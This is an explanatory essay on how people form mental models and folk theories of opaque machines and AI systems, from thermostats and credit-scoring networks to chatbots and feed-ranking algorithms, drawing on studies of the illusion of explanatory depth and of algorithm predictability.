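# How people understand and oversee opaque AI systems, and when they mistake competence for agency

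## What it means to understand a machine, and what it means to call one an agent

People use and supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose workings they cannot follow. A bank officer acts on a neural network's credit score, a programmer accepts code that a language model wrote, and a manager approves work that software did over several hours with nobody watching each step. Psychology and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, can examine how people manage this. The subject is also philosophical, because when a machine does a task well, people are inclined to think that it wants something or knows what it is doing. Whether they are mistaken depends on the meaning of understanding, competence and agency, words that people use loosely in everyday speech.

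### Opaque systems

A system is opaque to a person who cannot trace its outputs to causes they understand. Opacity therefore depends on the person. A car's brakes may be opaque to the driver but clear to the mechanic. A system can be opaque even to someone who has a full inventory of its parts, if they cannot explain why it produced a particular output.

One source of opacity is secrecy, when the company that runs a system knows how it works but does not disclose it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) points out that social media platforms tend not to explain exactly how they rank posts, so users have to guess. Disclosure would fix this. A second source is a user's lack of training to understand what the company discloses, which a course or an expert adviser might remedy. A third is complexity so great that even experts cannot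 understand the system, in which case disclosure and education are not enough.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) invent a case that raises all of these issues. Lucie applies for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550 on a scale that runs to 1,000, and the bank turns her down. When she asks why, the bank hides nothing. It shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 "neurons" each, joined by about 150,000 weighted connections. Each neuron is a small program that takes in a list of numbers, applies a mathematical function and passes the result on. The bank also shows her the list of some 100,000 numbers that represent her finances and social media history, and lets her watch the calculation run from the top layer to the bottom, where the 550 appears.

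Lucie still doesn't know why her application was rejected. Her lack of training is only part of the reason, since the bank can't explain it either. The bank can point to the number that represents her income, but it can't tell her whether her income, some late credit card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter led to the rejection. One obstacle is that nobody can hold so many numbers in their head, but Cappelen and Dever doubt that it would help if somebody could. When Lucie asks what one neuron's output, 13,483, means for her creditworthiness, the bank replies that the number means nothing by itself.

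How the network was trained explains much of this. The programmers trained a general-purpose network on millions of old cases that human assessors had already scored, without writing any rule for scoring applicants. After each attempt, the program compared its score with the assessor's and adjusted its weights slightly to reduce the difference. With other data, the same starting network could have learned to predict people's political affiliation. Lucie's network is also tiny by current standards. Popowski and colleagues describe language models with hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about a million times the number of connections in SmartCredit.

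### Predicting, explaining and controlling

Understanding a machine can mean being able to predict what it will do, explain why it does it, or control it so that it does what one wants. People who have one of these abilities often have the others, but not always. For example, many people can predict and control what a refrigerator does without being able to explain why it cools.

Predicting, explaining and controlling a machine are different abilities, and a person can have some of them without the others. Most refrigerator owners can predict that turning the dial towards cold will make the milk colder by tomorrow. Few could explain that a fluid takes up heat as it evaporates in pipes inside the cabinet, then gives off the heat at the back after a compressor has squeezed it. A physics student who can explain this may have no idea what the "4" on a particular dial will do to the milk. A hotel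 guest with a sealed minibar can predict that the drinks will be cool but can't change their temperature. A tenant with an unmarked dial can learn to control her refrigerator by turning the dial, waiting a day, feeling the milk and repeating this until the temperature suits her, even though she couldn't have predicted the effect of any single turn and still can't explain it.

The same goes for SmartCredit. Lucie wants an explanation. Her bank may be content to predict how the network will score the next thousand applicants, and a regulator who has found the network treating some group unfairly needs a way to change it. Failing to understand a system in one of these ways does not imply failing in the others. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a language model that classifies posts as political or not. Most people could predict its answers quite well, even though it has little in common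 with a brain and they could not explain its calculations. The researchers therefore distinguish between what is complex for a computer to execute and what is complex for a person to grasp.

### Mental models and folk theories

People predict what a machine will do by using a mental model, an internal picture of the system that lets them imagine how it would respond to different actions. The model need not resemble the machine's insides. Popowski and colleagues also use the refrigerator as their example, since nobody has to know the thermodynamic cycle to have a good model of the controls. A model is good if it serves the task at hand, so a cook and a repairer will have different models of the same refrigerator, and both may be good. Designers are supposed to decide which model they want users to have and convey it through the controls and labels.

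Someone can rely on a mental model for years before it misleads them. Suppose they think a refrigerator's dial works like a tap, letting in more cold the further they turn it. They will correctly predict that a colder setting makes the milk colder. They will also turn the dial all the way up to chill a warm bottle quickly. This does not work in a simple refrigerator, because the dial only sets the temperature at which the compressor switches off. Until then, the compressor runs at the same rate whatever the setting.

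A folk theory is a looser, informal and often partial explanation that people use to make sense of a system. It can include things that a mental model usually leaves out, such as the motives of the people who built the system. "The site buries posts with links because the company wants to keep us there" is a folk theory about a social media feed. According to Popowski and colleagues, people tend to rely on folk theories when an algorithm is too complex for them to form a structured model of it. They may hold conflicting theories, and may keep using one that the algorithm's behaviour contradicts. Researchers have mostly collected folk theories to learn about users' worries and perceptions, and have less often asked whether the theories are true. The boundary between folk theories and mental models is not sharp, because a folk theory definite enough to yield predictions serves as a mental model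 and can be checked against what the system does.

### Three stances towards a chess program

People sometimes picture machines as having beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of this in his 1971 article "Intentional Systems", which describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do. His running example was a chess-playing computer.

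Taking the physical stance means predicting what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For the chess computer, this would mean using the charge in every circuit element to work out what the circuits will do next, and so which move will appear on the screen. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, a page of course notes, describes the job as prodigious but possible in principle. Coyne (2023), in *Intentional systems*, notes that Dennett thought people usually take this stance when something isn't working as it should, as when a match fails to light because it is wet. Similarly, if a loose cable makes the computer's screen go dark in the middle of a game, the explanation has nothing to do with chess.

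The design stance relies on knowing how a thing is built and what it is for. Someone who has read the program may know that it searches four moves ahead and counts a queen as nine points. They can then work through its instructions on paper to predict its next move, without considering the circuits. The prediction holds as long as nothing malfunctions.

The intentional stance requires no knowledge of a chess computer's circuits or code. One treats the computer as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe (the rules, the position on the board) and what it ought to want (to win, to keep its queen), and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. For example, if I leave my queen undefended, it will take her. This is the only stance a human opponent can use against a strong program during a timed game. It fails against a program that blunders at random.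 A weak player can seldom use it to predict a strong program's exact move, because that would require finding the best move, but can still predict that the move will be good and that the program will probably win.

For Dennett, whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how an observer tries to make sense of its behavior. On this view, saying that a chess program wants its opponent's queen means that treating it as having that desire helps predict its moves. Sometimes this way of predicting works but adds nothing, as when someone credits a thermostat with beliefs about the room's temperature. Anyone who knows what a thermostat is for could already predict its behavior just as well.

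Dennett's chess computer ran a program that a person could read, at least in principle. Networks like SmartCredit are harder to predict from the design stance. Their engineers designed a training procedure and can state its aim, which is enough to predict that the scores will generally resemble those of the human assessors, but not enough to predict much about Lucie. The physical stance isn't feasible. Someone facing such a system may find the intentional stance the most informative one left, and is likely to take it whether or not they have any view about what goes on inside.

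### Competence, comprehension and agency

Competence is reliable success at a task, however it is achieved. Comprehension is understanding why one's actions work. In humans the two usually occur together, so people infer one from the other, and exams depend on this inference. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, argued that the inference is unsafe in general because both biology and computing are full of competence without comprehension.

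Dennett's biological example is the cuckoo chick, which hatches in another bird's nest and pushes the host's eggs over the edge so that it gets more of the food. A biologist can easily see the reason for this behaviour, but the chick doesn't need to know it. It follows a routine that natural selection has favoured. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. They explain why the behaviour exists, but no mind had to contain them for the behaviour to arise. In 1868 the Victorian critic Robert MacKenzie complained that Darwin's theory put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom" as the maker of living things. Dennett thinks MacKenzie described the theory correctly and that his only mistake was to be outraged by it.

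Before Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, "computer" was a job title. Human computers, many of them women and many with degrees in mathematics, understood arithmetic, but Turing realized that they didn't need to understand it to do the job. A machine that responds only to the symbol in front of it and its own current state can do the same sums without error, and instructions it can follow in this way are enough to build up any computation. In a 2013 talk, *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they*, Dennett summed up both Darwin's idea and Turing's as "competence without comprehension."

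Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees, and that the more a system can do, the less persuasive it sounds to insist that it comprehends nothing. Others, including the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, hold that some aspects of human minds lie beyond any Turing machine. Dennett's remark does not refute them, nor does it give a way to measure how much a given system comprehends. He himself thought there was no principled answer to how much one must know to understand a concept. His two cases establish only that good performance by itself does not show that the performer grasps what it is doing.

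Agency has a thin and a thick sense. In the thin sense, an agent acts to achieve goals. It selects actions by what they lead to, and tries another route if one is blocked. A chess program fits this description fairly well. A pocket calculator does not, although it is extremely competent at multiplication. In the thick sense, an agent acts on intentions for which others can hold it to account. They can ask for its reasons, and blame it if the reasons are bad. People can blame a player who moves a piece while the opponent is out of the room, but they don't hold a chess program to account for its moves. Dennett made a similar distinction in 1971 between the intentional stance and a "personal stance", which builds on it by adding a moral attitude towards the system as a person.

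People may see intentions where there is only competence, as in the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with understanding them. They may also make the opposite mistake, dismissing a system that does pursue goals as mere mechanism and then failing to anticipate what it will do. Dennett observed both tendencies in the study of animals, where "romantics" read too much into clever behaviour and "killjoys" too little. Philosophers and AI researchers still dispute which mistake people are making about current AI systems.

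### Language models, AI agents and the people who oversee them

Most of that dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train on text to predict what comes next and then usually train further to answer and act on requests. Given a passage, an LLM computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software around it picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again on the longer text. The industry uses "AI agent" to mean a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools. Typically, an LLM writes a command, such as a web search or a line of code, and other software runs it and adds the result to the text from which the LLM continues. A system can be called an AI agent whether or not it has agency in either sense.

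Reliance means acting on a system's output. It is appropriate when the output is right and inappropriate when it is wrong, so a person can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude, so an officer who distrusts SmartCredit may still follow its scores because the queue is long. Because appropriate reliance depends on whether the output is right, a person who cannot see how an opaque system reached its answer often has to decide whether to rely on it before they can know if doing so is appropriate.

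Human oversight means monitoring an AI system and being able to detect its errors and intervene. An employee who reads an AI agent's log of actions but cannot stop the agent is only an observer, and a stop button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when something has gone wrong. Being able to predict a system's behavior does not guarantee being able to catch its errors. Popowski and colleagues, citing earlier research, treat these as distinct tasks. A bank officer might learn to predict exactly which applicants SmartCredit will reject without knowing which of them would have repaid the loan.

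## Why people keep a shallow understanding of the machines they use

People can use a machine successfully for decades while knowing very little about how it works. They tend to think they understand it better than they do until they try to explain it. In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

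*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. The researchers first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote explanations of four of them in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. They gave lower ratings after trying to explain the items.

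Someone rating how well they understand a zipper probably pictures the slider going up and the teeth closing behind it, and gives themselves a five. When they start writing out how it works, they find they can't say what inside the slider pushes the teeth together, or why the teeth then hold when pulled sideways.

Adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures far more accurately than their understanding of how things work (Mills and Keil, 2004, *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*). This is probably because they can easily check those kinds of knowledge in their heads. A person trying to recall the capital of Peru either comes up with a name or doesn't. Someone who says they can cook pasta has usually done it, and can run through the steps. It is harder to tell when an explanation is complete. Someone asked how a zipper works can answer "You pull it up and it closes"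 without noticing that they have stopped too early. People also seldom have to explain how a zipper works, so they seldom find out that they can't.

Part of the illusion may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. If participants interpret the question the same way, their high first ratings may be fair answers to the easier question of whether they can operate the device. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, found that people estimate their knowledge more accurately when they are told to consider the mechanism rather than the function.

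Misreading the question can't be the full explanation, because people also make mistakes when researchers test their knowledge directly. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, tested people's understanding of basic bicycle design and found frequent and serious errors, such as believing that the chain goes round both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. Bicycle experts made fewer errors but still made some, as did people who had a real bicycle in front of them.

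### Explaining one thing and doubting another

According to the usual account of the illusion, trying to explain a zipper reveals gaps in one's knowledge of zippers, so it should not change how well people think they understand helicopters. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, using three online experiments with 240, 327 and 264 participants. Each participant rated their understanding of six items from 1 to 7, explained one, and then rated all six again.

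In the first experiment, the average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the device that people had explained, and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the other five. The researchers warn against concluding that explaining a different device works better, because the pattern varied by device.

The second experiment added a control group that typed out a dull description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. Their ratings also fell, from 3.56 to 3.37. Among those who explained a device, ratings fell from 3.47 to 3.11 for that device and to 3.03 for the others. About half of the drop therefore seems to come from rating the same thing twice, an effect that earlier studies without such a control could not separate from the effect of explaining. The instructions also now defined "understanding" for everyone as being able to give a full causal chain. The first ratings were about half a point lower than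 in the first experiment, perhaps because some people there had rated their ability to use the devices, but the two experiments had different participants.

The third experiment mixed zippers and speedometers with snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China. After people explained one item, their ratings of how well they understood the others fell by 0.42, compared with 0.15 in the control group. Ratings of the explained item fell by only 0.21. People who explained speedometers or snow thought they understood that item slightly better afterwards, but they rated their understanding of the rest lower.

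Writing about speedometers can't show people a gap in their knowledge of snow. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people who struggle to explain one thing may generalize the feeling of ignorance, or that the illusion may be ordinary overconfidence. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. More people finished the control task than the explanation task, so dropouts may have affected the comparison. The researchers did not measure how long the effect lasts but suspect it is brief.

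### Two theories of a thermostat

These experiments show that people's understanding is shallow, but not how they get by with it. In the best-known study of that question, *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and concluded that Americans use two folk theories of the thermostat.

People who hold the valve theory make the same mistake that people make about the refrigerator dial. They think a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster, as if they were opening a tap. In the feedback theory, the furnace runs at one speed, and the thermostat turns it on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct, and the valve theory wrong.

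Suppose a couple come home to a cold house and want it at 68°F. The husband holds the valve theory, so he turns the dial to 85 to heat the house faster, planning to turn it down later. The wife holds the feedback theory, so she sets the dial to 68 and leaves it there, because 85 would not get the house to 68 any sooner. The husband also thinks he has to keep the temperature steady by balancing the heat coming in against the heat leaking out, so he turns the dial up when the weather gets colder. His wife expects the thermostat to adjust the heat automatically.

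Kempton noticed that the husband's actions often turn out well. In many houses some rooms get chilly in cold weather, whatever the temperature at the thermostat in the hall, so turning up the dial helps. A person who comes in from the cold doesn't feel warm as soon as the air reaches 68, because their clothes and the walls are still cold, so overheating the air for a while makes them more comfortable. The valve theory also correctly predicts that higher settings burn more fuel, but it gets the reason wrong. The extra fuel replaces the extra heat that a warmer house loses through its walls and roof.

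The feedback theory can even mislead people about whether to turn the heat down at night. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no point in doing so, because the furnace would then have to warm every object in the house again. He was wrong, because a cooler house loses less heat all night. To see this, he would have needed a theory of heat loss as well as one of the thermostat. For this reason, Kempton worried that converting everyone to a simple feedback theory might waste more energy than it saved.

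He may be too generous to the valve theory. Someone who believes in feedback can still turn up the dial because they feel cold, and a valve theorist could make the same mistake about reheating the house in the morning. But people can keep a wrong theory even if it works less well than the right one, as long as it keeps them reasonably warm.

Kempton roughly estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Of the 12 people he interviewed in detail, two gave the theory in full and at least three more gave part of it. A Welsh study had asked residents of 38 new houses whether turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster, and 62% said it would. Kempton also had two years of thermostat records from 26 New Jersey townhouses. One household changed the setting when people got up, went out or went to bed, while another changed it at least hourly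 whenever someone was awake. He attributed the hourly changes to the valve theory, but he had not interviewed these families and acknowledged that they might instead have been arguing about the temperature.

In *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, Revell and Stanton (2013) could recognize the feedback theory in householders' descriptions, but found other thermostat models hard to classify. They argue for studying people's models of the whole heating system and all its controls. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed the radiator settings in 47 flats for a year and found that about a quarter of households hardly touched the controls, so they may never need a theory of how the controls work.

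### Why experience does not correct the theory

Using a machine seldom tests a person's theory of how it works. To find out whether a higher thermostat setting heats the house faster, someone would have to time the furnace at 68 and at 85 degrees on two equally cold days, but people who are cold just want to get warm. Some people don't even act on their theory. Kempton's clearest valve theorist, a well-educated man he calls Bill, compared the thermostat to a gas pedal. But Bill thought it sinful to turn the heat all the way up, so he sometimes set the dial to the temperature he wanted and waited, as a feedback theorist would.

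Even when Bill met contrary evidence, he kept his theory. He remembered his parents' furnace going on and off by itself during the night, which a valve cannot do, and decided their thermostat must be a more sophisticated kind. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had only thought of this because of the questions, had since forgotten it, and had probably gone back to using his own thermostat as before. Three other people told Kempton they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of turning up the dial to heat the house faster.

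Machines also show their users little of how they work. The house warms up whichever theory its owner holds, and the owner feels the temperature of the room, not the rate at which the furnace burns. Kempton mentions evidence that people choose the feedback theory on their own when they can see the system operating. The bank that uses SmartCredit is in a worse position than the thermostat owner, because it can see whether the applicants it accepts repay their loans but not whether Lucie, whom it rejected, would have repaid hers. Users may also forgive some of the errors they do notice.

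Other people usually have the knowledge that a user lacks. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) describes people as having a skeletal framework of expectations about how things work and an ability to judge whom to rely on for the rest. Someone whose furnace fails needs to know to call a heating engineer and not a plumber, which is much easier than learning to repair it. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) suggests that scientists' understanding may not be so different from the lay person's coarse and patchy one, and that science works because scientists learn to draw on what others know.

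This arrangement can make people overconfident if they mistake access to knowledge for knowledge itself. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the possibility that people feel they know whatever a search engine or an AI system could easily tell them. Relying on other people's expertise is also a problem with a system like SmartCredit, because users may assume that somebody at the bank understands why Lucie's score was 550 when no expert does.

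Finally, when an explanation is easy to read, people tend to take the ease as a sign that they have learned something. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which learners became overconfident about material that felt fluent, and argues that the features students like best in an AI tutor, such as smooth conversation and immediate answers, may teach them least. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which a chatbot's instant, fluent answer removes the difficulty that normally prompts people to stop and check, so they accept the answer, especially if they are new to the subject.

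People can keep a shallow understanding of a machine without being overconfident about it. Bill had a detailed theory of his thermostat but described himself as "ignorant" about it. He knew that experts would explain it differently, but he kept his theory because it worked for him.

### Judges and algorithms

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and was sentenced to six years, partly because an algorithm estimated that he was likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that the algorithm was proprietary and he could not find out how it had calculated his risk. Judges often don't explain their own assessments of risk either, but this seems to bother people less. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) proposes that this is because people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions, an error called the illusion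 of explanatory depth, and do so more than they do for algorithms' decisions.

They ran three experiments with about 400 online participants each. One was about a judge or an algorithm assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending, another about a recruiter or an algorithm assessing job applicants from videos, and the last about a radiologist or an algorithm looking for osteoarthritis in MRI scans. Half of the participants rated how well they understood the decision process before trying to explain it, and the other half rated it afterward. The scale again ran from 1 to 7.

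| Decision-maker | Average rating before explaining | Average rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm assessing applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People who gave their rating without explaining first thought they understood the humans much better than the algorithms. Most of that gap disappeared in the groups who had to explain first, though they still claimed to understand the recruiter somewhat better than the algorithm. Each participant gave only one rating, so the drop that Meyers and colleagues found when people rate something twice cannot account for these results.

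Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to projection. People imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it in roughly the same way. They do this less with an algorithm, because it is less like them. To test this, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge a defendant's risk, and told others that they find it very hard. Participants then rated their understanding of how a judge or an algorithm makes that judgment, tried to explain the process, and rated their understanding again. After the explanation, ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points in the "easy" group but only 0.48 in the "hard" group. Ratings for the algorithm fell by similar amounts in both groups (0.72 and 0.91). People's ratings of their own understanding also correlated more closely with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than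 for the algorithm (0.48).

In another experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm. The writing reduced the drop for the radiologist from 1.06 to 0.36 points, and again made no significant difference for the algorithm.

The participants had no information about how any of these decision-makers worked, so the results may not apply to people who have it. A fall in someone's rating shows only that they became less confident, and the experiments did not compare the ratings with how judges or algorithms actually decide. If similarity encourages projection, people might project more onto a chatbot that writes in the first person than onto a risk score, but these experiments did not test that.

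The researchers conclude that society may be holding algorithms to an unreasonably high standard of transparency, especially where an algorithm is more accurate than the person it replaces. Their results undercut the idea that sending Loomis's case back to a judge alone would have made the decision easier to understand. But they do not show that he was wrong to want an explanation, and one could equally conclude that judges should explain more.

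### Overestimating one's work with a chatbot

People who use an LLM can also misjudge their own performance. Without tools, a person's work is a fair guide to their ability, so a beginner's essay usually reads like a beginner's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that an LLM breaks this link, because a beginner can hand in an essay that looks like an expert's even though part of the competence behind it remains in the LLM.

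Researchers at Aalto University in Finland had people solve logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test and estimate how well they had done, with extra pay for accurate estimates. Those who used ChatGPT did better on the problems but overestimated their scores, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a 2025 news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT. Most rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and often they just pasted in the question and accepted the answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* reports that the two studies had 246 and 452 participants, and that ChatGPT users in the first gained about 3 points but overestimated their scores by about 4.

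The researchers had expected to see the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. Among ChatGPT users, the effect disappeared, and users generally overestimated themselves. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were more overconfident. One possible explanation is that people who know a lot about AI know what such systems can do in general, but not whether a particular answer is right.

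How much of the overconfidence can be attributed to ChatGPT depends on the comparison group, which the two accounts describe differently. HIIT reports that half of the participants used AI and half did not. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also mentions participants with and without access to an LLM, but gives the 3-point gain in the first study relative to a "normative baseline", a reference score for the test. This is a weaker comparison than one with people randomly assigned to work alone, because the people behind the reference score may differ from the participants in other ways. People also tend to overrate themselves slightly without AI, so not all of the 4-point overestimate can be attributed to using it.

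A newer experiment found no such overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted how many of six final-test questions they would get right. Every group underestimated its scores on average, by 0.93 questions for the people without AI and 0.53 for the AI-only group, and the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant. The task and test differed from Aalto's, so the two results can both be right, but working with an LLM evidently doesn't make people overconfident in every setting.

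None of this tests the illusion of explanatory depth itself, since solving a logic problem is different from explaining how something works. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint about an experiment with 102 university students, comes closer. One group put four questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. A second group received the same texts without a chatbot, and a control group received nothing. All the students then saw the questions, predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote explanations, and rated them.

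The gap between prediction and later self-rating was largest in the chatbot group. These students also wrote less accurate explanations than those who had read the same texts directly. The texts were identical, so the difference can't come from what the chatbot told them. It may come from reading less carefully, or from asking and getting an answer, which could feel like working something out. This is early evidence, because there were only about 34 students per group if the groups were equal, and the preprint's abstract gives no effect sizes. Explanations of an AI model's own decisions can produce the same illusion.

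Daniela da Silva Fernandes, one of the Aalto researchers, suggests that an AI system could prompt users to explain their reasoning further, so that they discover the limits of their knowledge. This would build Rozenblit and Keil's procedure into the system. If the effect is as brief as Meyers and colleagues suspect, the system would have to prompt users often, which they might find tiresome.

### When shallow understanding is harmless

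For most machines, a shallow understanding is sensible. Nobody has time to learn how every device in the house works, and understanding a zipper perfectly would not help anyone close it better. Kempton judged folk theories by how well they serve their users, and by that standard the valve theory does fairly well. Its main drawbacks are unnecessary trips to the thermostat and some wasted fuel when people forget to turn it down.

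A thermostat's owner can get by with a shallow understanding of it because they can feel whether the room is warm, which is the result they care about. Mistakes do little harm, and the owner can correct them by turning the dial back. The house behaves in much the same way from one winter to the next, so rules that worked last year still work. If the furnace breaks down, they will notice the cold and can call someone who knows how to fix it.

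An AI system can lack any of these features. Code from an LLM may run correctly on every example a programmer tries and still mishandle a date that won't come up until February. This is a silent defect, an error that no visible check or failure reveals. The programmer's shallow understanding does no harm when the code draws a chart for a meeting, because anyone would see if the bars were the wrong height. It becomes dangerous when the programmer uses the same method for a payroll system and takes the absence of complaints as evidence that the code works.

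## How people learn to predict and steer an AI system they cannot inspect

A programmer who can't follow how an LLM produces code can still learn how it behaves by working with it. After a few months she may have a good sense of which requests go well and how to reword the ones that don't. People learn to ride horses this way, without knowing much about what goes on inside the horse. Whether this works for an AI system depends on what the system does and on whether the person wants to predict it, choose jobs for it or keep it under control.

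### What makes a complex algorithm predictable

Popowski and colleagues propose that people can accurately predict what an algorithm will do if and only if the concept behind it is available, compact and aligned. These conditions match three steps in forming a mental model. A person has to notice what the system responds to, fit it into one idea, and apply that idea to new cases and get the same results as the system.

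A concept is available if it comes to mind easily when someone sees what the algorithm does. Most people looking at a social media feed will think of likes, because the number of likes appears under every post. If a feed ranked posts by how many bananas their authors had eaten that day, nobody would guess the rule, even though it is simple. Availability also depends on the person. A birdwatcher will soon realize that a program is separating crows from ravens, while most other people will see only black birds.

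A concept is compact if a person can hold it in mind as one thing, even if it combines several measurements. For example, people lump likes, views and reposts together as "engagement". If a program flags ten unrelated dog breeds, the concept it uses is not compact, and even a dog expert would struggle to discover the full list. Training can make a concept compact. Chess experts remember a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, while beginners may try to memorize where each piece stands.

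A concept is aligned if the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way. This is easy for recency, since everyone reads a date alike. But people disagree about what is funny, so someone who correctly works out that a feed favors funny posts may still predict the wrong ones. An algorithm can also fail this condition by being inaccurate, like a program that is supposed to tell cats from dogs but often mixes them up. (In AI safety, "alignment" usually means something else, namely giving AI systems goals that fit human values.)

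None of these conditions limits how much computation the algorithm does. Simplicity alone doesn't make an algorithm predictable, since a random number generator can be one line of code and people still can't predict its output.

Part of the theory is true almost by definition. Someone who has found the right concept and applies it exactly as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm correctly. It is less obvious that people can find the concept just by looking at the algorithm's output, or that failing to meet one condition is enough to prevent them from predicting correctly.

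### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

Popowski and colleagues recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each of them to one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Participants saw a feed with some of the algorithm's highest-ranked posts at the top and some of its lowest-ranked at the bottom, but no description of the rule. They then predicted which post in each pair of new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so random guessing would be right half the time. After each pair, they learned whether they were right in the practice round but not in the test round.

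Five of the algorithms met all three conditions, and the other twenty failed at least one. The table gives some examples.

| What the algorithm ranks by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing quality, as scored by the LLM GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
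| How caring the post is, as judged by a mediocre classifier | Yes | Yes | No |

Participants were right 85% of the time about the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time about the other twenty. The two groups did not overlap, since people got 79.6% right on the hardest of the five and 61.6% on the easiest of the twenty. Meeting only one or two conditions produced no statistically significant benefit. The complexity of the computation mattered little, since participants did well with GPT-4o's scores for writing quality and badly with a simple count of pronouns.

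Participants also described the rule they thought the algorithm followed. Those who got it exactly right correctly predicted 97.5% of the rankings, and those who got it completely wrong correctly predicted 55%, so finding the rule was harder than using it. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that matched the algorithm fully or closely, and 125 of those had one of the five algorithms that met all the conditions.

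Some people predicted well with the wrong rule. In the likes condition, many thought that replies, retweets or views also counted. This didn't hurt their predictions, because the post with more likes in each pair always had more of the others too. One woman put the post with fewer words first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm she was predicting used the ratio of likes, retweets and views. Like Kempton's husband turning up the thermostat, she didn't know the real reason her theory worked. It would fail on a popular long post. About 8% of participants got at least 80% right with a theory that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all, so "only if" is too strong if it means that nobody can predict an algorithm without grasping its concept.

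The low scores should also be interpreted cautiously. In several of the misaligned conditions, the researchers deliberately added random noise to the ranking, which limited how well anyone could do even with the right rule. They also decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions, and treated each condition as either met or unmet, though they acknowledged that real algorithms lie on a spectrum.

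### Why folk theories of feeds survive

People's wrong theories were based on whatever was easiest to see on the screen or whatever they already believed about social media. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other engagement, 44% thought it used them. Smaller numbers wrongly suspected that the algorithm used the date (19%) or the post's political leaning (17%).

When practice showed that a theory was wrong, people often added to it instead of dropping it. One participant started out thinking that newer posts came first, but after a few mistakes concluded that replies, retweets and likes mattered as well. More than fifty people described similar changes. Few of them said how the features combined. A list of features without weights is hard to refute, because the date can explain why a new post with few likes comes first, and the likes can explain why an old post with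 many likes does. Such a list also gives little help in predicting the next result.

Popowski and colleagues think that something similar happens on real platforms. Most feeds probably combine too many things for any accurate theory to be simple enough for users to find. Some users settle for a theory such as "it shows you what the company wants you to see". This is easy to think of and remember, and may help them decide whether to leave the platform, but they can't use it to predict which of two posts will appear first. Others hold several theories at once and pick one after the fact. They may do this more because they don't know which is right than because they believe them all.

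The experiment is a poor guide to how people's theories develop over months of use. It lasted about twenty minutes, and the algorithms never changed or adapted to individual users. Platforms use few of these algorithms. Using only political posts probably made rules about content easier to spot, since the posts differed less in other ways.

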